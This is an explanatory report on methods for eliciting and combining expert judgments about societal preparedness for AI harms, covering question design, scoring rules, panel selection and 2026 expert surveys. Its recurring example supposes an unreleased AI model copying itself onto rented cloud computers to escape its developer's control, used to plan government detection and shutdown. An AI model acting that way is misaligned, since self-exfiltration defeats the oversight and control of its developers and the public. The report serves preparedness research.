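# How to Combine Expert Judgments on Whether Society Is Prepared for AI Risks

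## The question, the experts and the basic concepts

Specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) safety disagree about whether society is ready for serious harm from AI systems. In this debate, preparedness means the ability of institutions such as governments and companies to prevent, detect, contain and recover from that harm. Past data are of little help because the most serious incidents under discussion have not happened, so governments and researchers turn to people with relevant knowledge. Expert elicitation is a formal way to obtain their judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges. Engineers and regulators have long used it where data are scarce, in fields from nuclear safety to food safety. Once several experts have answered, someone has to combine their answers into one verdict or explain why that is not possible.

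### What the question asks

A scenario in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows what being "prepared" involves. An unreleased AI model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. If that happened today, who would detect it? Which agency would be responsible, whom should it consult, and what legal powers would it need to shut the model down? These questions are about institutions as they now stand, and the team argue that they are easier to answer than how likely such an escape is.

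In a small pilot, the same team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against a range of scenarios. In some scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would defeat the whole response. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two raters per capability, and they call the numbers illustrative. The pattern is still plausible, and if preparedness does depend on every such capability, excellent detection cannot make up for authorities who are unable to act.

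Preparedness also depends on the specific threat. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. An expert who said in 2019 that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic might have been right about influenza but wrong about COVID-19.

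Judging whether preparedness is "adequate" requires an adequacy threshold, meaning a stated level of preparedness, or of remaining risk, at which preparedness counts as adequate. Where to set that level is partly a question of values. For this reason, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of risk tolerance to policymakers and democratic deliberation. An expert may well know better than a minister how quickly a cloud provider could cut off a runaway model, but it is much less clear that the expert knows better how much risk the public should bear.

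### Why a count of opinions does not answer it

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between April and June 2026. According to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, only 5 percent believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI development. This does not necessarily mean that the other 95 percent believed society was unprepared.

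The wording does not support that reading. A summary CFR published in July describes the same 5 percent as the share who expect that institutions *will* keep up, which is a forecast. A respondent could think that the courts lag today but will have caught up by 2035. Neither version includes a threshold, and an agency might trail well behind the technology and still be able to contain an incident.

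Another difficulty is that the respondents, as Brandt and Segal say, are not a statistically representative sample. CFR recruited them from its own members and a network of partner institutions, and only 237 of the 362 responses covered every section. Of those who rated their own knowledge, 73 percent claimed familiarity or deep familiarity with international relations or global governance, compared with 39 percent for technical developments in AI. Whether that mix is right depends on which part of preparedness they are judging, because judging whether a society could spot a runaway model takes different knowledge from judging whether it has the legal power to stop one.

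Even with perfect wording and a perfect sample, counting yes and no answers loses the strength of each person's belief. Suppose a hundred experts each put the probability of adequate preparedness at 0.45, and another hundred each put it at 0.02. If they had to answer yes or no, everyone in both groups would say no, but the large gap between their estimates matters to a government deciding how much to spend. Verbal scales help only a little. In the questionnaire for the same survey, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents rate the chance of a binding AI treaty from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and two people who tick "unlikely" may have 10 percent and 40 percent in mind.

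A count can also mix beliefs about the world with preferences. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed national security professionals in 2026. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61 percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of continued American leadership in AI. A respondent who sees a 1 percent chance and would tolerate half a percent is included in that 61 percent, while one who sees a 10 percent chance and would tolerate 20 percent is not, even though the second respondent thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely. IST also asked about probability alone, which is easier to interpret. On that question, 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least 10 million people.

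Expert judgments can also depend on when they are collected. The survey opened on 30 April 2026, according to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, later said that cybersecurity incidents after the survey closed would surely have influenced the results.

Finally, votes are not always independent evidence. The statistician O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, advises people who lead expert discussions to weigh the strength of the arguments, because an argument is not twice as valid when two people make it. If forty experts have read the same influential report, they may provide fewer than forty independent sources of information.

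### Putting the question, obtaining judgments, combining them

Keeping three steps separate avoids much confusion: putting the question, obtaining each expert's judgment, and combining the judgments. As is common, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, use "expert elicitation" for both obtaining and combining judgments. But either of these steps can go wrong even when the other is done well, and neither can make up for a vague question. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) lists defining the question well among the steps that every method of obtaining probabilities from experts requires.

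*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three. It draws on the answers of 272 experts questioned in late 2025.

- **The question.** How likely is each of 24 risks to cause harm at each of five levels of severity within five years, under a stated scenario? "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage.
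- **The judgments.** Experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously over three rounds, saw their peers' responses, and could revise their own.
- **The combination.** The researchers took the mean across the panel. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5 percent if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards.

Saeri and colleagues caution that such means summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. They add that small changes to the definitions of severity could move individual risks across the 10 percent line they use for comparison. That weakness comes from the question, so more careful averaging would not remove it.

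The last step, combining the judgments, also raises doubts. Rae and Alexander observe in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that people trust a safety analysis more when it draws on several experts and a recognised technique for combining their judgments, and then ask whether the extra trust is justified. O'Hagan raises a more philosophical worry about whose belief the combined probability represents. If a formula produced it, it is nobody's belief. It may still be a useful number, but that has to be argued separately.

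The practical literature mostly covers three kinds of method. *Equal weighting* counts every expert's judgment the same, most simply by taking an average. *Performance weighting* gives more influence to experts who did well on seed questions, which are questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. The best-known version is the mathematician Roger Cooke's Classical Model. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer anonymously, receive feedback on the group's answers and reasons, and answer again.

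Equal weighting and performance weighting are rules for combining judgments, while Delphi is a way of obtaining them, so it is slightly misleading to list the three as alternatives, as people often do. Touzet and colleagues describe Delphi as a technique for reaching a reliable consensus, but the organisers normally still have differing answers after the last round. O'Hagan notes that they must then apply a pooling rule, a formula that turns many probabilities into one. Saeri and colleagues used a plain mean, so their study used both Delphi and equal weighting. Another team could run the same rounds and finish with performance weights. O'Hagan mentions that the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), can accommodate seed questions and weighted pooling. Comparing Delphi with equal weighting therefore means little unless we know how the organisers combined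 the Delphi panel's final answers.

### Probability, calibration, resolution and scoring

When an expert gives a probability of 0.3 that the authorities could contain a serious AI incident, the number expresses a degree of belief. It cannot be a frequency, because there is no long series of such incidents in which to count successes. O'Hagan traces this interpretation to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. It is often explained through betting. A person whose probability is 0.3 would regard 30 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if the event occurs. Two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief without either making a logical error, but each must be consistent, so an expert who gives 0.3 to containment must give 0.7 to its failure. Each should also revise the number as evidence arrives.

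Beliefs can be consistent and still fit the world badly. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated expert gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 percent occur. It takes many answers to establish that an expert is well calibrated. Ranges can be checked in the same way. O'Hagan cites studies in which people gave intervals that they were 95 percent sure contained the true value. In some of these studies, perhaps as few as 65 percent of the intervals did. The usual explanation is overconfidence, but O'Hagan cautions that researchers may have picked quantities with surprising values, in which case the intervals were more reasonable than they look.

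A good forecaster needs more than good calibration. Suppose 10 of 100 agencies will fail an emergency exercise. Someone who gives every agency a 0.1 chance of failure is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ten will fail.

To check any of this, the question needs a *resolution*, meaning a date and a rule for settling its true answer. "Will the national incident team acknowledge the first alert within an hour in next June's exercise?" resolves in June, from the team's log, but "Is society adequately prepared?" has no such date or rule. A question about what would happen in a serious incident may never resolve if no incident occurs. Jackson and colleagues describe this problem for models of catastrophic AI risk: nobody can show that a model is valid without comparing it to actual outcomes, yet the models are meant to help people avoid those outcomes.

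If a question resolves, a scoring rule measures how well the expert's probability matched the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

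Suppose an expert believes there is a 0.7 chance that the incident team will acknowledge the alert in time. Reporting 0.7 gives a score of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the team succeeds and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it fails. Given the expert's belief, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the expert exaggerates and reports 0.9, the possible scores become 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected score rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

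Honest reporting gives the lowest expected Brier score whatever the expert believes. If the expert believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. A *proper scoring rule* is a score that a forecaster maximises in expectation by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is a penalty, so it meets this definition once its sign is reversed.

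Squaring the distance between the reported probability and the outcome gives experts a reason to report what they believe. If the penalty were the distance itself, an expert who believed an event had a probability of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Experts would then have a reason to overstate the probability of anything they thought more likely than not.

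### A panel of three

The running example is an invented panel of three experts, A, B and C. The panel uses a deliberately simple standard, under which preparedness is adequate only if someone would detect a serious AI incident in time (D) and the authorities could contain it (R). R concerns whether the authorities have the means to contain an incident, so it can be true even if D is false.

| Expert | Probability of D | Probability of R | Probability of both |
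|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |

The last column is the product of the other two because each expert treats D and R as independent. O'Hagan defines two quantities as independent for a person if learning about one would not change what that person thinks about the other. For example, if B learned that monitors would catch the incident in time, B would still give containment a probability of 0.30.

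Real experts might well reason differently, for instance because a government that pays for good monitoring probably pays for a good response team too. Jackson and colleagues remark that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. In this panel, the assumption makes little difference to each expert's own figure. However strongly B thinks D and R are linked, B's probability for both together must lie between 0.95 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.25 and 0.30, the smaller of B's two probabilities. The same limits hold for C, and for A they are 0.90 and 0.95.

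A is fairly confident that preparedness is adequate. B and C are equally doubtful, but for opposite reasons. B trusts the monitoring but doubts that the authorities could act, while C trusts the authorities but doubts that anyone would raise the alarm in time. A minister who saw only the last column could not tell B from C, even though B would want new money spent on containment and C would want it spent on detection.

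## Turning "adequate preparedness" into questions experts can answer

A, B and C put the probability of both timely detection and effective containment at 0.9025, 0.285 and 0.285, but nobody has told them how high it must be for preparedness to count as adequate. If the threshold is 0.95, all three would say that society is unprepared. If it is 0.9, only A would say that society is prepared. If it is 0.25, all three would say so. Changing the threshold can therefore reverse the panel's unanimous verdict even if no member's view of the institutions changes.

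### Separating the facts from the acceptable risk

The threshold for adequate preparedness is partly a question of values, so an organiser can ask about it separately from what institutions could do in a given event. The organiser might ask experts this factual question: "Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers next March. What is the probability that the authorities will shut down every copy within 72 hours?" Whoever has the authority to decide should answer the question about values, which is what probability of failure to accept, given what it would take to lower it.

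Asking experts about several deadlines lets a government choose its standard later without calling the panel back. One expert might give a 0.4 probability of containment within 24 hours, 0.7 within 72 hours and 0.85 within a week. If the government then decides it wants a 0.8 chance of containment within a week, it can see that this expert thinks the standard is met.

Estimates of probability can't be fully separated from value judgments. The meaning of "serious" and "in time" in the panel's standard depends on which harms people care about, so whoever commissions the work has to define them first. Feelings about risk can also influence the probabilities experts give. An expert who finds any chance of catastrophe intolerable may be tempted to underestimate the chance of containment. Asking separately how much risk is tolerable at least gives the expert another place to express that opinion.

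An elected government, or a regulator answerable to one, is the best candidate to set the adequacy threshold, because the people who would suffer the harm can hold it to account. Experts can still advise on what a threshold would cost to meet and whether anyone could tell if it had been met. Touzet and colleagues propose one arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds fixed beforehand. Otherwise, someone who had already seen the estimates could pick a threshold that gives the verdict they want.

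Leaving the choice to AI companies has drawbacks. Several have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities at which they promise extra safety measures. Mengesha and colleagues note that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. Governments already make such choices, though the choices can look like technicalities. For example, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years, and emerging risks more than two years away.

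### From scenarios to government capabilities

In a method published in August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues postpone the argument about thresholds. They adapt capability-based planning, which defence planners have used for decades. Planners using this approach work out what an organisation would need to be able to do across many possible events, rather than preparing for the one they think most likely.

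The team begin with four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class, they specify in advance three axes with two values each, then look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves recursively. When several scenarios fit the same combination, the team use the most severe.

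Variety matters because a lopsided set of scenarios produces a lopsided list of capabilities. Of the 15 scenarios that once guided American emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism. Stating how the scenarios are meant to differ does not remove bias, but it lets critics see which distinctions the team thought important and propose others.

Next comes the list of capabilities, each defined as a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "compute", for instance, means that a government can cut off an AI system's computing power. For each capability in each scenario, raters then answer three yes/no questions, which the team call gates:

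- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable*: could a generally competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?

They also give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from no noticeable difference to a change in the course of the crisis. Externalities measures the downsides of the government's own action, from only money and effort to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk. A capability that fails the first gate gets no further ratings. One that fails the second is not ruled out, but the government would have to build it before the crisis.

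### One scenario through the gates

This example returns to the escaped model and the capability of cutting off its computing power. The timeline and ratings are invented, but the steps follow the team's rules. The model copies itself on a Monday. Its developer finds out on Wednesday and tells the government. By the following Monday, copies are running in countries that will not cooperate.

Raters first define the capability, which here means ordering cloud providers to shut down the rented machines. They then look for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and the order could reach its target. On the first Monday, the need exists but the government does not know about it. Raters must assume that enabling capabilities, such as the government's own monitoring, are absent, so they cannot suppose that it finds out before Wednesday,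 which is therefore the earliest moment that meets all three conditions.

On Wednesday, every copy is still with a provider that would obey a shutdown order, so the raters give effectiveness a 3. Nothing else would stop the copies, which makes the capability necessary. The shutdown would also cut off other customers, including a hospital, and the raters give externalities a 2.

They judge the deployable gate last and at a later moment, just before delay would make the action less effective or more harmful. If the raters think a competent government could not improvise the legal powers and the contacts by Sunday, then cutting off compute is something to prepare in advance.

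Whether the scenario should be a priority depends on the decision rule. The team offers several, and the table applies five of them to these ratings, assuming that the raters class the scenario as a global catastrophe, one level below an existential catastrophe.

| Decision rule | Conditions | Cutting off compute |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable; effectiveness 2 or 3; externalities 1 or 2 | Passes |
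| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3; externalities 1 or 2 | Passes |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness 2 or 3; externalities 1 | Fails |
| Load-bearing | Necessary; effectiveness 2 or 3 | Passes |
| Worst-case | Necessary; effectiveness 2 or 3; existential scenario | Fails |

A government that refuses to harm bystanders would drop this capability even if it agreed with every rating. Most of the value judgment is therefore in the choice of rule, where a minister can see and dispute it. Some remains in the ratings, because they treat harm to people who faced little of the risk as especially bad, which is partly an ethical opinion. To rank capabilities, the team calculates the share of scenarios in which each one passes the chosen rule.

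### What the pilot found

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and the total may be higher because nobody had rated the other 52. If a response needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 0.9 chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or about 0.28. To reach 0.9 overall, each capability would need about a 0.99 chance of working. Real capabilities probably succeed and fail together to some extent, which would raise the overall chance above 0.28, but not above 0.9.

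The biological scenarios, by contrast, had few indispensable capabilities, and one scenario about concentration of power had none. The raters also thought a competent government could improvise more often in biological and cyber crises. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62 percent of the applicable capabilities needed advance preparation, compared with 36 percent in cyber scenarios.

Most decision rules produced similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilisation qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems came first with 32 percent. The general agreement may not hold in a larger exercise, because each capability had only one or two raters. If it does hold, governments could start on the common priorities before deciding how much risk they will accept.

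Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this approach. A rating is an informed guess where no state has ever acted. Giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral, because whoever chose the scenarios has then effectively set the weights. Having several experts rate all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take thousands of judgments.

The method identifies what a government would need, but not what any particular government has. This is its most important limit for anyone who wants a verdict on preparedness. Even with a complete set of ratings, someone would still have to examine the actual agencies, laws and equipment of a country such as Britain or Japan to show that it was adequately prepared.

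### Three ways to put the question

Anyone who asks experts about a country's actual institutions also has to choose the form of the question. The simplest is a rating, such as "How ready is this country for a serious AI incident, from 0 to 100?" Ratings take little effort to collect, they can cover many countries, and low scores on particular items point to possible gaps. But no later event could show that 60 was right and 40 wrong, and a 60 is as open to interpretation as "unlikely" on a verbal scale. A rating also can't be compared with an adequacy threshold unless someone has worked out what level of remaining risk it corresponds to.

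A second approach is to ask experts for the probability of a defined harm under stated policies, as Saeri and colleagues did. The answer can be compared directly with a threshold, but it combines how dangerous AI is with how well institutions would cope. Suppose one expert sees a 2 percent chance of a serious incident and a 50 percent chance that the authorities would fail to contain it, while another sees a 10 percent chance of an incident and a 10 percent chance of failure. Both put the probability of an uncontained incident at 1 percent, even though the second has far more confidence in the authorities.

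Asking experts for the same probability under two policies helps, because the difference shows what they think the extra preparation would achieve. But only one of the policies will be adopted, so at most one of the two answers can be checked.

In the third form, experts estimate a measurable quantity, such as the number of hours until someone detects an incident. These questions have the clearest resolution, especially if the organisers can run an exercise, but the number may not measure what the organisers intended. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, counted the days from 31 December 2019 until each country confirmed its first case of COVID-19. Among countries that had found a case by 20 February, those at highest risk of importing the virus from China took a median of 28 days, against 41 days in the next risk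 group. Countries that received more infected travellers had more chances to find one. The researchers did not know when the first infected traveller arrived in each country, so they could not separate slow detection from late arrival.

An AI exercise avoids that problem if the organisers control when the simulated incident begins. It still cannot show whether six hours is fast enough, which depends on the threshold, or whether the agency that receives the alert could act on it.

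### A readiness rating against a real pandemic

Ratings of overall readiness have had one large test, the COVID-19 pandemic. The Global Health Security Index came out in autumn 2019, weeks before the disease appeared. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced it, using a framework from a panel of 21 experts. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 based on 140 questions. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

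The index did poorly in the first comparisons with countries' actual pandemic performance. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 wealthy countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests as of 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd for performance and the United Kingdom 35th. The correlation between index rank and performance rank was −0.41, so countries with better ratings tended to do worse.

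That result is somewhat suspect because the data include implausible recovery rates of 124 percent for New Zealand and 0.45 percent for the United Kingdom. Haider and colleagues did not use recovery rates and still found that countries with higher scores had more deaths per million, although the correlation was weak (0.31). In their regression, the share of the population aged 65 and over predicted deaths, but the index did not.

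The correlation also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was 0.52 early in the pandemic. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction one would expect if preparedness saved lives.

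Researchers then corrected for two distortions. Countries with good health surveillance count more of their deaths, and rich countries, which tend to score well, have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of each correction 300 days into national outbreaks. Using reported deaths, a 10 percent higher index score was associated with a death rate about 3 percent higher. After researchers adjusted for incomplete counting, the same difference in score was associated with a death rate 7 percent lower, and after they also adjusted for age, 10 percent lower. The last figure was barely distinguishable from no effect, and the other two were not distinguishable from it.

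The best-known favourable result comes from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They compared index scores with excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in 183 countries. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at American rates. The correlation was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

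This finding also calls for caution, because the relationship disappeared when the researchers used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. The GHS Index website also lists NTI, one of the index's producers, among the institutions behind the study. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) had already adjusted for age, under-reporting and several other factors in 177 countries and found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. They did find that trust and low corruption were associated with lower infection rates.

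Later work suggests the answer depends on which countries one compares. A briefing by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, also titled *The Global Health Security Index*, describes their December 2025 analysis of the 2019 scores. Outside island states, a score 10 points higher predicted about 73 deaths per 100,000 people in a place that would otherwise have had 100. They found no meaningful relationship among islands. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries and found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, so the index may partly have been measuring wealth and general state capacity.

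Researchers still disagree about whether the index predicted anything, even though it appeared nearly seven years ago and they can check it against millions of deaths. An AI readiness index would have far fewer outcomes to check against, and the surveillance problem would probably recur, because countries that monitor AI systems well would record more incidents.

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) reply that such indices are meant to find gaps in capacities, not to predict outcomes. They argue that these capacities are necessary for a good response but do not guarantee one, since leaders may fail to use them and the public may not trust the government. This defence is reasonable, but it means a high score cannot establish that a country is adequately prepared.

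Even a low score on one capacity may be weak evidence that a country is unprepared. The 2019 index gave New Zealand 36.7 out of 100 for early detection, ranking it 107th in the world, yet by May 2020 the country had one of the lowest COVID-19 death rates among wealthy countries. An island that can close its borders has a partial substitute for good surveillance. Experts who see a gap therefore also need to say whether anything else could do the same job in the given scenario, which is the test in Mengesha and colleagues' "necessary" gate.

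## Choosing the panel and obtaining each expert's judgment

Few people know enough to judge every part of a country's preparedness. An AI researcher may know how quickly an escaped model could copy itself, but not which agency can order a cloud provider to shut down its machines. A policy adviser may know the law, but not whether the order would arrive in time. Emergency planners know how agencies behave in a crisis, and security officials may have seen exercises and intelligence that outsiders have not. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, are practised at turning evidence into probabilities but depend on others for much of that evidence.

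### How the choice of experts shapes the answer

Suppose B builds monitoring tools and trusts the monitoring but doubts the authorities, while C is an emergency planner who thinks the opposite. An organiser who recruits three people like B and one like C will get an average probability of 0.79 for timely detection and 0.46 for effective containment. With three people like C and one like B, the two averages are swapped. Everyone on both panels gives 0.285 for detection and containment together, so the overall verdict is the same, but the first panel would spend new money on containment and the second on detection.

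Panels can easily leave out emergency planners. The questionnaire that CFR sent to foreign policy experts in 2026 listed professional domains from AI research to economics and civil society, but not emergency management. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the IST survey, groups respondents' expertise under headings such as technology policy (55 percent), defence (35 percent) and diplomacy (28 percent), but has none for emergency management. Some respondents may well have that experience, but neither survey shows how many do, or how many of those also understand AI. People with deep knowledge of both are probably scarce, because there have been few serious AI incidents to respond to.

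Experts from neighbouring fields can also see the same danger differently. Of the 25 people who answered the IST survey's section on chemical and biological weapons, 70 percent thought that AI already made bioweapons meaningfully easier to develop or would do so within three years. IST quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised by this agreement because she hears much less of it from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This is only her impression from conversations, but it suggests that a panel of biologists might have given a different answer.

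Even the panelists' ages can change the result. In the CFR survey, 54 percent of respondents expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to spread to dozens of states and other actors by 2035. Brandt and Segal report that 32 percent of the 95 respondents aged 65 and over expected it to stay concentrated, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. About 57 percent of the other respondents expected concentration, so excluding the oldest group would have reversed the majority.

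### Three surveys from 2026

Three surveys from 2026 come close to the question of preparedness, but none of them asks its whole panel whether society is prepared.

| Panel | Sample and recruitment | Closest question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy experts | 362 responses from CFR members and partner institutes | How well will domestic institutions have kept pace with AI by 2035? | 5 percent expect them to keep pace |
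| National security practitioners | 111 of 350 people invited, through professional networks and respondents' suggestions | Could operators regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace? | None highly confident, 28 percent somewhat confident |
| AI safety leaders | 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk who let the organisers publish their answers | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median 25 percent, mean 34 percent |

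For the first question, each respondent had to give a single forecast covering domestic institutions "in different countries". The examples were regulatory bodies, courts and civic infrastructure, which leaves out emergency response teams. Only about 240 people completed that part of the survey, so the 5 percent amounts to about a dozen. The question cannot establish the claim in CFR's summary that the experts agreed "no one is prepared to govern" the AI capabilities that could be coming.

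The national security survey had more direct questions about readiness, but only small groups answered the most relevant ones. The 42 people who answered the question about regaining control were mostly cybersecurity specialists, and 48 percent of them said it depended entirely on implementation. The section on nuclear weapons also had 42 respondents, almost none of whom thought the American government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. These results are informative about particular dangers, but they don't measure preparedness in general.

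The whole panel did answer a question about the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. Speed of response came first with 59 percent, followed by legal and regulatory frameworks with 48 percent. These answers rank the weaknesses but don't show whether the defences are adequate despite them. On a question relevant to detection, 39 percent were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AI system with human-level abilities in every field, and 39 percent were sceptical.

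Respondents also disagreed about what probability of catastrophe to accept for the sake of AI leadership. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 35 percent of respondents set their limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one. Only 56 people gave concrete answers both to this question and to the one about the probability of catastrophe, so the 61 percent who put the risk at or above their own limit are about 34 people. About nine of them chose the same range for both, so their estimates could be above or below their limits.

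The AI safety leaders answered in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security. Their question was about an outcome and did not mention AI, so the answers could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and some of that spread probably reflects different readings of the question. Inferring a view of preparedness from any of these answers would be hard, because someone who answers 25 percent may think that institutions are weak or that the threat would overwhelm even strong ones.

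### Who answers and who does not

People who ignore an invitation may think differently from those who accept. In the national security survey, 87 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That is about 97 people, if all 111 respondents answered the question. If all 350 people invited had replied, the share could in principle have been anywhere from 28 to 96 percent, depending on the other 239. Neither extreme is believable, but the bias could still be large. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who consider AI an important policy issue, and Saeri and colleagues say that the experts who volunteered for their Delphi study may be unusually worried.

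Organisers can reduce this problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The team kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract people with strong views on the subject. This was sensible, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities of disaster. The team also offered 50 dollars after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Only 15 percent replied, but the team checked for response bias and found no signs of any that would change the results much.

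At an invitation-only event, selection begins with the guest list. One critic of the summit survey argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of views, recommended memos that promoted some of those views, and then polled them. An organiser accepted the point about the guests as fair for an event focused on existential risk, but thought the critic overstated the memos' influence, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them. The organisers had also warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated attention.

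Professional interests can bias an expert's judgment in either direction. An employee of an AI company may play down a danger, or exaggerate it because doing so makes the product sound powerful. A safety researcher's career depends on others taking the problem seriously. An official may defend an agency's readiness, or understate it to obtain a larger budget. Funders have views as well. The Future of Life Institute, which supported IST's survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely.

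None of this shows that anyone answered dishonestly, and excluding everyone with an interest would remove many of the people who know the most. It is more practical to record each expert's employer and funding and to publish the results by group, so that readers can see whether only company employees think society is prepared, or only safety researchers think it is not.

### What wording does to the numbers

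The safety leaders' median of 25 percent is not directly comparable with the 5 percent that Grace and colleagues found among AI researchers. The researchers answered more than two years earlier, and their question was specifically about AI and had no deadline. The safety leaders are probably more worried, given how the summit chose its guests, but these figures do not measure how much more.

Organisers who reuse a question from another survey may still get results that are hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted a question from the 2023 survey for an audience at Harvard. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank for a number, and AI had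 advanced considerably since the 2023 survey. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

To isolate the effect of wording, organisers can randomly assign different versions of a question to members of the same panel. Grace and colleagues did this in 2023. Their forecasts are now history, but the comparisons still show how sensitive experts can be to the form of a question:

- **Tasks or occupations.** Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two versions also differed in their instructions and in the questions that came before them, so the choice of noun may not explain the whole gap of 69 years.
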